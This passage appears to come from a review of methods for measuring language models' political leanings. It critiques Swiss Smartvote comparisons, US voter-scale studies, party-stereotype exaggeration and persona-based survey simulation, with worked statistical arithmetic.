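Wightman and colleagues also varied which of a model's 20 answers they counted, and this changed which questions stayed in the comparison. DeepSeek V4's overall similarity ranged from about 0.59 to 0.65 as a result. The gaps between groups of respondents were much more stable, which is another reason to look at gaps instead of scores.

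### A direct test with Swiss politicians

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the Swiss study by Joel Barmettler, includes a direct test of whether it matters if one compares models with a party's average or with its members. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and used 67 of its questions. He compared the models with 184 elected members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, who belonged to six parties. The answers "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no" counted as 100, 75, 25 and 0, and agreement was

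$$\text{Agreement} = 100\left(1-\frac{\overline{(a_{\text{model}}-a_{\text{party}})^2}}{100^2}\right)$$

where the bar means an average. Barmettler calculated it in two ways, once by averaging over a party's individual politicians and once by using the party's mean answer to each question. The choice changed the level of agreement by 3 to 8 percentage points. It didn't change the direction of the trend, in which models agreed most with the left and least with the right, or the outcome of any of the study's statistical tests. Replacing squared differences with absolute ones kept the trend's direction for all 66 models too.

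The formula uses squared distances, so those 3 to 8 points should be the parties' variances. That would mean the answers of politicians in the same party had a standard deviation of roughly 17 to 28 points on the 100-point scale, about the difference between "yes" and "rather yes". If so, using individual members instead of party averages can change the gap between two parties by at most about 5 points.

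That is too little to change a comparison between the far left and the far right, but it could matter for parties that are close together. The leading models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats only 4 points more than with the Centre, a party in the middle of the spectrum. So some neighbouring parties may have switched places even though the overall trend from left to right stayed the same.

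American voters are much less united than these politicians. If answers to the abortion question were scored as 0 or 100 on Barmettler's scale, the variance would be about 13 points for Democrats and 23 for Republicans. Both are well above the Swiss range, and the gap of about 10 points between them is twice the largest possible among the Swiss parties.

Comparing pairs of people also suggests that politicians in a party agree with each other more than its ordinary supporters do. Two politicians from the same Swiss party agreed 88.6 percent on average. On whether abortion should be legal, two Democrats would agree about 75 percent of the time and two Republicans about 55 percent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the Swiss formula counts a "yes" and a "rather yes" as nearly full agreement, and the American figures come from a single divisive issue. Still, there is good reason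 to expect a real difference, because parties choose their candidates, candidates know that voters will read their Smartvote answers, and Switzerland has six major parties to sort people into, compared with America's two. In Broockman's surveys, state legislators also took the same side across issues more consistently than the public did.

In Switzerland, the choice of questions made far more difference than whether models were compared with party averages or individual members. Barmettler also had nine leading models vote on 48 real referendum proposals, but excluded one because it refused so often. He compared their votes with each party's official recommendation, which hides any disagreement among its members. The correlation between how far right a party was and how much a model agreed with it averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire but +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most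 with the Centre. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 points lower on the referendums than on the questionnaire, compared with 6 points lower for the centre-right FDP, although some of the drop came from having only two possible answers.

One likely reason is that some models voted against most proposals for change. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties support change more often, so a model that nearly always votes no will look further from them without being more conservative.

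Researchers could test this properly for the United States without a new survey, because the polls behind OpinionQA record each respondent's answers. They could compare a current model with each party's average answer, its distribution of answers and its members' individual answers, then count the questions on which the closer party depends on the method. Judging from the arithmetic, most of these would probably be questions on which the parties barely differ or the model picks a middle option.

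## Whether a model to the left of the average Democrat is extreme

A model far enough to the left is closer to Democrats than to Republicans however researchers measure the distance. Critics often go further and call such a model extreme. The best evidence for their claim comes from Aldahoul and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), who placed about 40 models and 60,000 American voters on a single political scale. Several of the models were to the left of the average Strong Democrat.

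There is little reason to doubt that the models leaned left in this test, but the result is much weaker evidence than it seems that they are extreme.

### One scale for models and voters

The voters' answers come from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. Aldahoul and colleagues chose 46 of its questions, covering health care, guns, immigration, abortion, climate change, police, government spending and a set of executive orders. Each question has a liberal and a conservative answer. They told 41 models to answer as a US voter would, in one word.

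They then used principal component analysis to turn each set of 46 answers into one number. This method finds the weighted sum of answers that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, so a question gets a large weight if people's answers to it correlate with their answers to many others. The first component, which serves as the ideology score, explained 32 percent of the variation. The score leaves out the other 68 percent, which includes most of what is particular to a person's views on any one subject.

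The researchers fitted the scale to the voters and then placed the models on it. This assumes that an answer indicates the same political leaning in a model as in a voter. If a model says "oppose" because it tends to reject any change, for instance, the scale will still count some of those answers as conservative and others as liberal, as if the model held those opinions.

The models' answers also depend on the instruction to answer as a voter. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded it in three ways, the new answers agreed with the originals at an average kappa of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement). When they asked the models to answer as language models, the average fell to 0.62, even after they left out models with too few usable answers. Without the voter role, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a comparable answer to only 2 percent of the questions. The researchers accept that they are measuring "role-conditioned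 behavioral regularities, not latent beliefs", so their scores describe how a model answers in the role of an American voter of unspecified party.

On the overall scale, every model was on the Democratic side, and most were closer to Strong Democrats than to any other group of partisans. The researchers also scored each issue separately, setting the average Strong Democrat at 0 and the average Strong Republican at 1. The revised paper gives 312 of these issue scores for 39 models. Of these scores, 168 (54 percent) are to the left of the average Strong Democrat and 12 (4 percent) are to the right of the average Strong Republican.

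### Left of the average and with the majority

Suppose 85 percent of Strong Democrats support a policy and 15 percent oppose it. If support counts as −1 and opposition as +1, their average is −0.70. A model that answers "support" scores −1, which puts it to the left of the average Strong Democrat even though it gave the same answer as 85 percent of them.

On any yes-or-no question that divides a group, the group's average lies between the two answers, while a model that always gives the same answer is at one end. The models in this study nearly always gave the same answer when asked again. In the first version of the paper, the agreement between a model's repeated answers to the survey was about 0.95 or higher for 29 of the 31 models.

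The same arithmetic shows how far to the left such a model will appear on the researchers' scale for a single issue. If p_D is the share of Strong Democrats who support a policy and p_R is the share of Strong Republicans who do, a model that always supports it is at

$$\frac{p_D-1}{p_D-p_R}$$

With 85 percent of Strong Democrats and 25 percent of Strong Republicans in favour, the score is −0.15/0.60, or −0.25. Many of the published scores are close to this. On health care, 32 of the 39 models have the same score, −0.21, and on government spending 29 share a score of −0.24. These models almost certainly gave identical answers to all the questions on each issue. A score of −0.21 is about what one would expect from a model that sided with a large majority of Strong Democrats every time.

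The formula also shows why some scores look very extreme. If 60 percent of Strong Democrats and 40 percent of Strong Republicans support a policy, a model that supports it scores −2, which is twice as far from the average Strong Democrat as the average Strong Republican is, but on the opposite side. Something like this seems to have happened when the researchers repeated the exercise with the 2024 survey. On a small set of questions about the Supreme Court, the median voter scores 0.98, almost the same as the average Strong Republican, and most models score −1.51, −0.22 or 0.98. Each of these scores is further from the next than the two parties' strong supporters are from each other. A score of −1.51 on such a scale is very weak evidence of how radical the model's answers were.

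Broockman's objection to yes-or-no questions applies here too. The survey has one question about letting states import prescription drugs from other countries and another about a single public Medicare programme covering all Americans. GPT-4o's answer to both was yes, although the second proposal would change American health care far more than the first.

### The share that the averages leave out

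Whether a model is extreme for a Democrat depends on what share of individual Democrats score at least as far to the left. Aldahoul and colleagues had a score for each of the 60,000 respondents but averaged the scores within each group before comparing them with the models.

The averages put almost no limit on this share. Suppose that 85 percent of Strong Democrats give the liberal answer to each of the 46 questions, and that a model gives the liberal answer every time. If the same 85 percent are liberal on everything, then 85 percent of Strong Democrats are exactly as far left as the model. If each person's answers are unrelated to one another, the share who are liberal on all 46 is

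$$0.85^{46} \approx 0.0006$$

or fewer than one in a thousand. In the first case the model is an ordinary Strong Democrat, and in the second it is to the left of nearly all of them. The averages, and the model's distance from them, are the same in both.

Real Strong Democrats are somewhere between these two cases, and real models aren't liberal on everything. The paper does include some of the missing information, in a section nominally about another topic.

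### Consistency is the lean under another name

Aldahoul and colleagues examined whether a model's answers were all on one side or mixed. They counted each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of the answers from each voter and each model. They call high variance "ideological inconsistency".

For answers coded this way, the variance adds nothing to the average. Let x_j be the answer to question j, n the number of questions and x̄ the mean answer. Every x_j is either +1 or −1, so its square is always 1, and

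$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2 - \bar{x}^2 = 1-\bar{x}^2$$

The mean is simply the share of conservative answers minus the share of liberal ones. Anyone who knows how far a person leans in either direction can work out the variance without seeing a single answer, and the variance can be turned back into the share of answers on the person's more common side:

| | Variance | Answers on the more common side |
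|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.79 | 73% |
| Weak partisans (average) | 0.75 | 75% |
| Strong partisans (average) | 0.61 | 81% |
| Models (average) | 0.60 | 82% |

(The last three percentages are approximate, because converting an average variance isn't quite the same as averaging the converted figures.)

These results put the models close to strong partisans in consistency, although the paper's introduction describes them as about as consistent as the median voter. Because the variance restates the lean, this repeats the finding that the models lean about as heavily as strong partisans do. The two measures differ slightly, since the variance counts all questions equally and the overall scale gives them different weights.

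The variance also can't separate the types of voter that Fowler and colleagues tried to tell apart. A true centrist, someone with strong views that cancel out and someone who clicks at random could each give 23 liberal and 23 conservative answers, which produces the maximum variance of 1.

However, if the variance is read as a measure of lean, it allows some comparison with individuals, which the party averages do not. An average model gives about 82 percent of its answers on one side, compared with about 81 percent for strong partisans. The typical model therefore looks quite ordinary among strong partisans, though the 81 percent combines both parties, and Strong Democrats may well be more one-sided than Strong Republicans.

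The first version of the paper also reports that the most consistent model ranked only in the 12th percentile of voters, meaning that about 12 percent of American voters gave more lopsided answers, in either direction, than any model tested. Suppose that half of these voters are on the left, that all of those are Strong Democrats, and that Strong Democrats are a fifth of the sample. Then 30 percent of Strong Democrats would be further left than the most one-sided model. The true figure could be quite different, but a figure close to zero would be surprising.

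### Base and tuned models

The same identity changes the meaning of the paper's comparison between base and tuned models. Aldahoul and colleagues put the questions to both versions of three models, ten times each, and used the most common answer. Tuning made all three more "consistent":

| Model | Version | Conservative answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | Base | 17 of 41 (41%) | 0.97 |
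| Falcon 3 | Tuned | 9 of 42 (21%) | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 12 of 46 (26%) | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tuned | 8 of 46 (17%) | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Base | 21 of 45 (47%) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tuned | 9 of 46 (20%) | 0.63 |

The paper gives only percentages, but these are the counts that reproduce its figures, and with them the formula above gives all six variances exactly. The tuned models have lower variances because they gave fewer conservative answers, not because of a separate change in consistency.

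The first column of results also does not show that base models hold balanced opinions, because answers chosen by coin flip would have a variance of about 1 on this measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers were close to an even split once they removed the effect of option order. Rozado, in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, also found base models closer to the centre than conversational ones when he asked for policy recommendations for the European Union, but he warns that base models often respond incoherently, which adds noise to any estimate of their politics. Random answering is a less plausible explanation for Llama 3.1 70B, whose base version already gave the liberal answer to about three quarters of the questions. For that model at least, most of the lean seems to come from before tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues describe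 the whole comparison as exploratory, and three models are too few to generalise from.

### A second measure with the same problem

Aldahoul and colleagues checked their result with item response theory, the method Broockman used to calculate scores from yes-or-no questions. This method estimates each person's position on a left-right line and gives a standard error, which is a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. They used the standard error to measure inconsistency.

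This sounds like a different kind of evidence, since one might expect someone whose answers don't fit together to be harder to place. But in the version of the model they used, the chance of a conservative answer to question j from someone at position x is P_j = Λ(β_j(x − α_j)), the same formula that Fowler and colleagues used for ideologues. The standard error is then approximately

$$SE(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j \beta_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j)}}$$

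This formula depends on a person's answers only through x, the position that the researchers estimated from them. Two people who answer the same questions and have the same estimated position will therefore have the same standard error, even if their answers differ. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021), which applies the theory to tests of computer algorithms, describes the general rule that a test's standard errors are lowest at the positions where its questions provide the most information.

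The political survey locates moderates more precisely than people at the ends, because each P_j(1 − P_j) is largest when both answers are equally likely and shrinks as one becomes nearly certain. The revised paper acknowledges this and therefore uses 1 divided by the standard error, so that moderates count as more inconsistent. That makes the second measure agree with the first, but only because both now measure how close someone is to the centre.

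If all 46 questions were alike and each β were 1, the two measures would be the same thing in different units. Writing V for the variance, the second measure would be

$$\frac{1}{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{46\,V}}{2}$$

or 3.4 for someone who split evenly and 2.6 for the average model. Real questions differ, so the match won't be perfect, but their agreement is no evidence that either one captures consistency.

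Test designers have measures that would work better. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response* (2025) describes person-fit statistics, which compare someone's answers with those expected from a person at the same position. Suppose two voters each give 8 conservative answers out of 46. The first gives them on the eight questions where the conservative answer is most popular, and the second on the eight where it is least popular. Both have a variance of 0.57, but a person-fit statistic would flag only the second voter's answers as unusual. Applied to models, it would show whether real voters hold similar mixtures of views.

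### Why the same models look moderate beside politicians

Aldahoul and colleagues also had the models vote on bills from Congress and cases from the Supreme Court. Most models were moderate compared with the justices, and also compared with members of Congress on a single left-right line. The first version of the paper added a second dimension, which the researchers interpreted as civil rights and social justice. On that dimension, the models were more liberal than most Democratic members.

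Political scientists have long had trouble combining estimates of this kind. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) points out that estimates of a politician's position can differ greatly depending on the data and assumptions used. Language models present another problem, because one that votes more or less at random will look like a perfect moderate.

Randomness seems to account for part of the result. The researchers note that the text of a bill or a case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. The models' answers were also less stable on bills than on the survey when the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options. GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with itself was 0.95 on the 2022 survey and 0.52 on the bills, while GPT-4o's was 0.97 on the survey and 0.78 on the bills. Of two sizes of Llama 3.1, the smaller was closer to Democratic members and the larger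 was closer to Republicans.

The revised paper measures how often politicians vote with the majority of their own party, but it gives the results as variances, which need the same conversion as before. The median variance for members of Congress is 0.19, which means the median member sided with their party about 95 percent of the time. Justices have no official party on the court, but the researchers group them by party. Their median variance is 0.30, which means the median justice sided with their group about 92 percent of the time.

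For models, the researchers instead recorded whether each vote matched the Republican majority or the Democratic one. The median variance was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on cases, and the paper describes both as essentially an even split between the parties. That is right for the cases, where 0.99 means that 55 percent of votes matched one party. On the bills, however, 0.66 means that 79 percent did, which is a substantial lean toward one party or the other.

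So the comparison with politicians mostly shows that a model's lean is much easier to detect when the question makes the political sides clear, and it doesn't show that the models are unbiased.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

People rarely ask a chatbot to support or oppose 46 policies in one word each. To see how models respond to more typical questions, Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations that American users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and put the users' questions to five newer models. Three other models then judged whether each response was liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers used the majority verdict. All three judges gave a valid verdict on 883 conversations:

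| Model | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 12.8% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 64.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 76.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 79.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 79.4% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 66.2% | 13.4% |

Every model gave more liberal responses than conservative ones, which is good evidence that the lean isn't just a product of survey questions. But between 64 and 81 percent of each model's responses were neutral, and a real Strong Democrat would surely have taken sides more often. The survey's one-word format doesn't allow a neutral answer, so a model that leans slightly on many questions looks the same as one that argues for the liberal side whenever politics comes up.

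The judges are a weak point here. They agreed with one another only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.38, and three of the six sets of answers came from the companies that made the judges. Some of their "conservative" classifications are also odd. On the 66 prompts about alternate histories involving Nazis, they classified 59 percent of Grok's responses as conservative, although a story in which Germany wins the war doesn't express a conservative position in American politics. Those responses make up about a third of all the Grok responses they classified as conservative.

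### What the scores for separate issues reveal

The researchers' strongest argument is that a single overall score hides large differences between issues, and their results bear this out. These are the 2022 scores by issue, with the average Strong Democrat at 0 and the average Strong Republican at 1:

| Issue | Median voter | Median model | Models left of the average Strong Democrat | Models right of the average Strong Republican |
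|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | 36 of 39 | 0 |
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | 35 | 0 |
| Climate change | 0.14 | −0.02 | 32 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 26 | 0 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.23 | 17 | 3 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.12 | 16 | 3 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4 | 5 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 2 | 1 |

The median model is almost exactly where the median voter is on gun control and abortion, but nearly all the models are to the left of the average Strong Democrat on spending and health care. Someone who knew only that models lean left overall would probably not have guessed this difference between issues.

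Models with similar average scores can differ widely on individual issues. The simple average of the eight issue scores is 0.32 for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.34 for its Claude 4.6 Sonnet, both close to the median voter's 0.30. But on health care Haiku scores 0.49 and Sonnet −0.21, while on abortion Haiku scores 0.01 and Sonnet 0.70.

The paper's larger argument, that models look moderate because their partisan positions offset each other, describes some models well. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE, for example, scores 1.45 on police and 1.13 on guns but −0.65 on climate change. The argument describes the whole group less well, since only 10 of the 39 models are to the right of the average Strong Republican on any issue.

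Some of the most striking mixtures of liberal and conservative views may also be unreliable. The first version of the paper used Mistral Nemo as its main example of a model with liberal views on social issues and conservative views on guns and police. The agreement among its answers when the options were shuffled was only 0.53, and the revised paper leaves it out of the issue scores, along with three other models that refused too often or gave answers that were unstable or depended on the order of the options. GLM 5 Turbo, which accounts for two of the 12 positions to the right of the average Strong Republican, gave few usable answers when the researchers reworded the instructions. Each issue has only four to eight questions, so one changed answer can greatly change a model's score on that issue.

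The differences between the steadier models seem real. GPT-4o scored −0.02 on guns in the 2022 survey and −0.28 on guns and police in the 2024 survey, while Grok 4 scored 1.05 and 1.36.

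## Comparisons in which the model answers for a party

Aldahoul and colleagues told models to answer as an American voter but didn't say which party the voter belonged to. Other researchers name the party. Some ask a model where Democrats or Republicans stand on an issue, and others tell it to play a particular Democrat or Republican, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they tried to steer models towards various groups. They then compare the model's answers with those of real party members.

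These studies test how accurately a model describes a party, not how the model itself leans. A model that always answers "legal" to the abortion question takes the liberal side, but it still describes Republicans accurately if it estimates that 36 percent of them give that answer, as Pew found. A model with no lean of its own could estimate 5 percent, which is far too low.

### How far models exaggerate the parties

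*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. Nine had a seven-point scale and one, on abortion, had a four-point scale. Higher numbers were always on the Republican side. Party members had placed themselves on each scale. Survey respondents had also guessed where each party stood, and the researchers asked six models to do this too, 20 times per question.

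These are the averages for four of the questions:

| Question | Republicans: own answers | Human guess | GPT-3.5 | Democrats: own answers | Human guess | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal (1) to conservative (7) | 5.11 | 5.19 | 6.00 | 3.46 | 2.95 | 2.42 |
| Government (1) or private (7) health insurance | 4.90 | 5.13 | 6.90 | 3.10 | 2.88 | 2.30 |
| Cut (1) or raise (7) defence spending | 4.69 | 5.12 | 6.70 | 3.68 | 3.63 | 4.10 |
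| Equal role for women (1) or place in the home (7) | 2.83 | 3.74 | 3.60 | 2.56 | 2.95 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5 usually moved the parties apart, and much further than people did. To put a number on this, Jeoung and colleagues borrowed a formula from research on stereotypes:

$$\text{predicted mean} = (1+g)\times\text{own-party mean} - g\times\text{other-party mean}$$

A g of 0 means the guess is accurate, and a g of 1 means it overshoots the party's real average by the full distance between the two parties. The average g was 0.44 for the human guessers, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for GPT-3.5.

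Suppose Republicans average 5 on a question and Democrats average 3. With these values of g, people would place Republicans at 1.44 × 5 − 0.44 × 3 = 5.88, and GPT-4 would place them at 1.89 × 5 − 0.89 × 3 = 6.78. For GPT-3.5 the formula gives 8.32, which is above the top of the scale.

That impossible answer shows a weakness of the averages. The formula divides the error by the distance between the parties, so a modest error produces a very large g when the parties nearly agree. On the role of women, where the party averages are only 0.27 apart, the human guessers' g is 3.26, compared with 0.05 on the liberal-conservative scale. Without the questions on women and abortion, the human average drops from 0.44 to about zero, while GPT-4's is still about 0.8. The published average therefore understates how much more GPT-4 exaggerated than people did on most of the questions. But these values are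 all for guesses about Republicans, and people exaggerated the Democrats' position more on the liberal-conservative scale.

The researchers also tried to reduce the exaggeration by explaining the bias to the models before asking the question. They measured the result with an index based on how many times more often a model gives an answer for Republicans than for Democrats. On four questions, GPT-4's index fell by a factor of 3.5, but this may not reflect an improvement, because the index would fall just as much if GPT-4's answers stayed the same and the researchers asked fewer times. They add one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that always gives an answer for Republicans and never for Democrats has a ratio of 21 after 20 runs and 6 after five, a 3.5-fold difference.

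### Where members stand and where the party stands

The survey asked members where they themselves stood, while the researchers asked the models where "the Democrats" or "the Republicans" stood. These questions can have different correct answers. If Republican voters average 5, Democratic voters average 3, and the Republican leadership and platform are at 6, a model that answers 6 has described the party's official position correctly but still gets a g of 0.5 under the formula.

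People seem to understand such questions in much the same way. Druckman and Levendusky found that people who answer questions about the other party think more about its politicians than its voters. Druckman, Klar and colleagues write in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that even the word "Democrats" makes people think of politically engaged ideologues. A model trained on what people write may well use the word in the same sense.

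The human guesses are a partial check, because people were also placing the parties rather than the parties' voters. If the models exaggerated only because party leaders are more extreme than their voters, people's guesses should have been about as extreme as the models'. But people can also misjudge the parties. Bordalo, Tabellini and Yang report in *Issue Salience and Political Stereotypes* that American voters exaggerate the differences between the parties.

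The party averages also seem to mix decades, including years when the parties were closer together. The data file that Jeoung and colleagues used combines surveys from many years, with 68,224 respondents in all, according to its codebook from ANES (2022). On the role of women alone, they counted 12,881 Democrats and 9,196 Republicans, far too many for one year's survey. Compared with such averages, a model that accurately described today's parties would seem to exaggerate their differences. The comparison with human guessers doesn't solve this, since the guessers were presumably describing the parties of their own time.

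Jeoung and colleagues dropped independents from the analysis and acknowledge that members of one party may side with the other on particular topics. The formula doesn't account for such people because it uses only the two party averages. On the role of women, Republicans' answers had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, about seven times the distance between the party averages.

A fairer test tells the model to be a party member and asks for that member's own opinion. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, did this with three American surveys. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones:

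| Compared with real respondents (1 = the same) | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.58 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation in answers that party explains | 2.46 | 7.56 |

Models still exaggerate when people and models answer the same kind of question. This is much better evidence than the ANES result, and it covers recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the furthest from real respondents on all four measures, though this result comes from only one of the surveys. It also answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

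The simulated Democrats were too liberal on average, too similar to one another and too likely to take the liberal side on everything. A researcher who has only a party's published percentages therefore can't safely use simulated members to work out how individuals combine their answers, because too many of the simulated members would agree with their party on every issue.

### Asking for one answer or for the whole distribution

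Simulated groups look too uniform partly because researchers often ask the model for one answer at a time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* compared this method with asking directly for the percentage of a group that would give each answer. It used 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study and divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, for a total of 1,680 combinations of question and group.

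For each combination, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as a member of the group, and repeated the request 20 times. They also asked it what share of the group would choose each option.

The repeated answers varied far less than those of real people. Their standard deviation was 0.423 lower on average, and in many cases all 20 answers were identical. When the model gave percentages, the standard deviation was only 0.042 too high. The percentages were also closer to the real distribution in 77 percent of the combinations, with an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.09, compared with roughly 0.20 for the repeated answers.

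Repeating the question worked better in some cases where nearly everyone in a group agreed, because the model's percentages then spread the group too widely across the possible answers. Other studies found the same advantage for united groups when models gave their own opinions.

The model was worse at predicting the average answers of conservatives than those of moderates or liberals. It may represent conservatives less accurately, but their answers may also be harder to predict. On several of the issues covered earlier, conservatives and Republicans disagreed among themselves more than liberals and Democrats did.

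These results come from one small model, and the survey was public before the model's training cutoff, so some of the percentages may have been in its training data. The groups were also based on ideology, not party. A "very liberal" group should be more united than Democrats as a whole, so the errors could be larger or smaller for parties.

In a much larger comparison, *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of getting multiple-choice answers from ten models, producing 32 million simulated answers. The models predicted votes in the 2016 American election and two German elections, and answers to seven Pew questions on social change. Each prompt described one real respondent, and the researchers combined the predictions for groups such as women or residents of a state.

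Asking the model to state a probability for every option generally gave the best match for groups. The benefit over reading the probability of the model's first token, which is the method used in OpinionQA, varied a great deal:

| Survey | Change in distance from the group's real answers |
|---|---|
| German election, 2025 | −0.296 |
| German election, 2017 | −0.219 |
| American election, 2016 | −0.028 (not statistically significant) |
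| Pew questions, 2021 | −0.016 |

(The figure for the Pew questions uses the Wasserstein distance. The other three use the share of answers that would have to change.)

For American data, the evidence that this method matches groups better is fairly weak. The stronger reason to avoid first-token probabilities is that they are unstable. The researchers reversed the options or replaced their full text with letters, and measured how closely each model's predictions agreed across these versions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Among the largest models, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.60 for stated distributions. Ahnert and colleagues don't claim that this carries over to studies of a model's own opinions.

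Having a model reason before answering didn't consistently help either. Some people are very hard to predict from a short profile. The hardest cases in the 2016 survey included a strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump and an extremely conservative, strong Republican in Texas who voted for Clinton. A model that always gives the most likely answer for each profile will leave such people out, so the simulated party will look more united than the real one.

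### Giving each simulated member a life story

Hwang and colleagues predicted a person's answers better by giving the model some of that person's other answers. Kang and colleagues tried to make simulated partisans more realistic with invented life stories. Base models answered a series of open-ended interview questions, and a second model rejected answers that were incoherent or contradicted earlier ones. This produced about 41,000 stories, averaging around 2,500 tokens each. The researchers then matched the stories to real survey respondents by age, party and other traits.

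One of their tests used Pew's 2022 question about how moral each party's members are, along with similar ones about intelligence, hard work and open-mindedness. For each party, they measured the gap between how its own members rated it and how the other party's members did. They also reported an effect size, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Dividing the gap by the effect size therefore shows how varied the answers were. These are the results for ratings of Democrats:

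| | Gap | Effect size | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Small with a short list of traits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Mistral Small with a long life story | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o with expert summaries of a life story | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |

Given only a short list of traits, Mistral Small, a base model, gave Democrats and Republicans almost the same opinions. The life stories restored much of the difference between the parties. The Wasserstein distance from real answers fell from 0.174 to 0.080 for Democrats and from 0.215 to 0.136 for Republicans. The standard deviation hardly changed and was too high in both cases, so the stories helped by making the parties differ rather than by adding variety.

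GPT-4o, a tuned model, produced a gap between the parties that was closer to the real one, but its answers were less than half as varied as real people's. It rarely chose options such as "a lot more moral". Its distance from real Democrats' answers was 0.155, nearly twice that of Mistral Small with life stories, but a researcher who looked only at the gap would have preferred GPT-4o.

In another of the surveys, longer stories gave closer matches, and rejecting inconsistent stories reduced the distance by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans. All of these tests were about how partisans see each other, so they are only indirect evidence about opinions on taxes or guns.

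### Variety that is only noise

A simulated party's answers can vary as much as a real party's because each member answers partly at random, rather than because members consistently disagree. If every simulated Democrat has a 60 percent chance of supporting a policy, about 60 percent will support it, but many will switch sides when a researcher asks again, while real partisans would mostly repeat their answers.

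Bang and colleagues checked this with a survey that asked people the same questions twice, ten days apart. They tried several popular ways of making simulated people more varied, including life stories, instructions to avoid stereotypes and settings that make a model's output more random. Real respondents switched sides on a question 8.1 percent of the time, while respondents simulated with Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so 14.9 to 18.1 percent of the time. When the researchers adjusted the probabilities to make the answers more stable, opinions on unrelated issues again became too closely linked.

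Giving each simulated person lasting differences from the rest of the party produced better results. A simulated Democrat might have little interest in politics, care a lot about tradition and be noticeably more conservative than other Democrats on taxes. People with less interest in politics got more of these differences, in line with Converse's view that politically engaged people hold more consistent opinions. The simulated respondents then switched sides 7.4 percent of the time, and the links between their opinions on different issues were close to those among real respondents.

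This method needs the party's real percentages to correct the model's answers, so it can't be used to find out what a party thinks. It also didn't clearly work for GPT-6.1-Sol. When the researchers corrected that model's answers separately for each party, the correlations between questions were less accurate than with the best of the simpler methods.

Models can also roughly reproduce the division between left and right while missing most of the variety in a population. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models choose between pairs of policy proposals in place of 3,268 real adults in Chile, France and Brazil. They used the choices to place the real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had only 0.4 to 10.5 percent as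 much variance as the real people's.

The researchers then told one model which end of the left-right scale was left and which was right. In Chile, the correlation between the real and simulated left-right divisions rose from −0.44 to 0.41, but the simulated people became even more alike.

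## Other groupings and comparisons that have been proposed

Most of the studies discussed so far compare a model with two parties. Researchers have also split the parties into smaller groups, compared one topic at a time, looked for individual people whose answers match a model's, and asked partisans to judge what models write. Some of these methods come from research on voters, and only a few studies have applied them to models.

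### Smaller groups within a party

A researcher can divide Democrats into Strong and Weak Democrats, or into liberal and moderate ones, and calculate each group's answers as before. In studies of models, Aldahoul and colleagues grouped voters by how strongly they identified with a party, and Santurkar and colleagues compared models with five ideological groups as well as with the parties.

Comparing a model with smaller groups can show roughly how far it leans, which a comparison with two parties can't. Text-davinci-003's similarity scores rise from the very conservative to liberals, where they peak at 0.721, and then fall to 0.711 for the very liberal. That drop is only 0.010, though, and differences of that size sometimes reversed when the researchers shuffled the answer options.

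Other groupings can also be compared with a group such as Strong Democrats. On a scale from −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican), Strong Democrats averaged about −3 in Aldahoul and colleagues' data, but non-binary respondents were further left. A model to the left of the average Strong Democrat may therefore be no further left than some other group of Americans.

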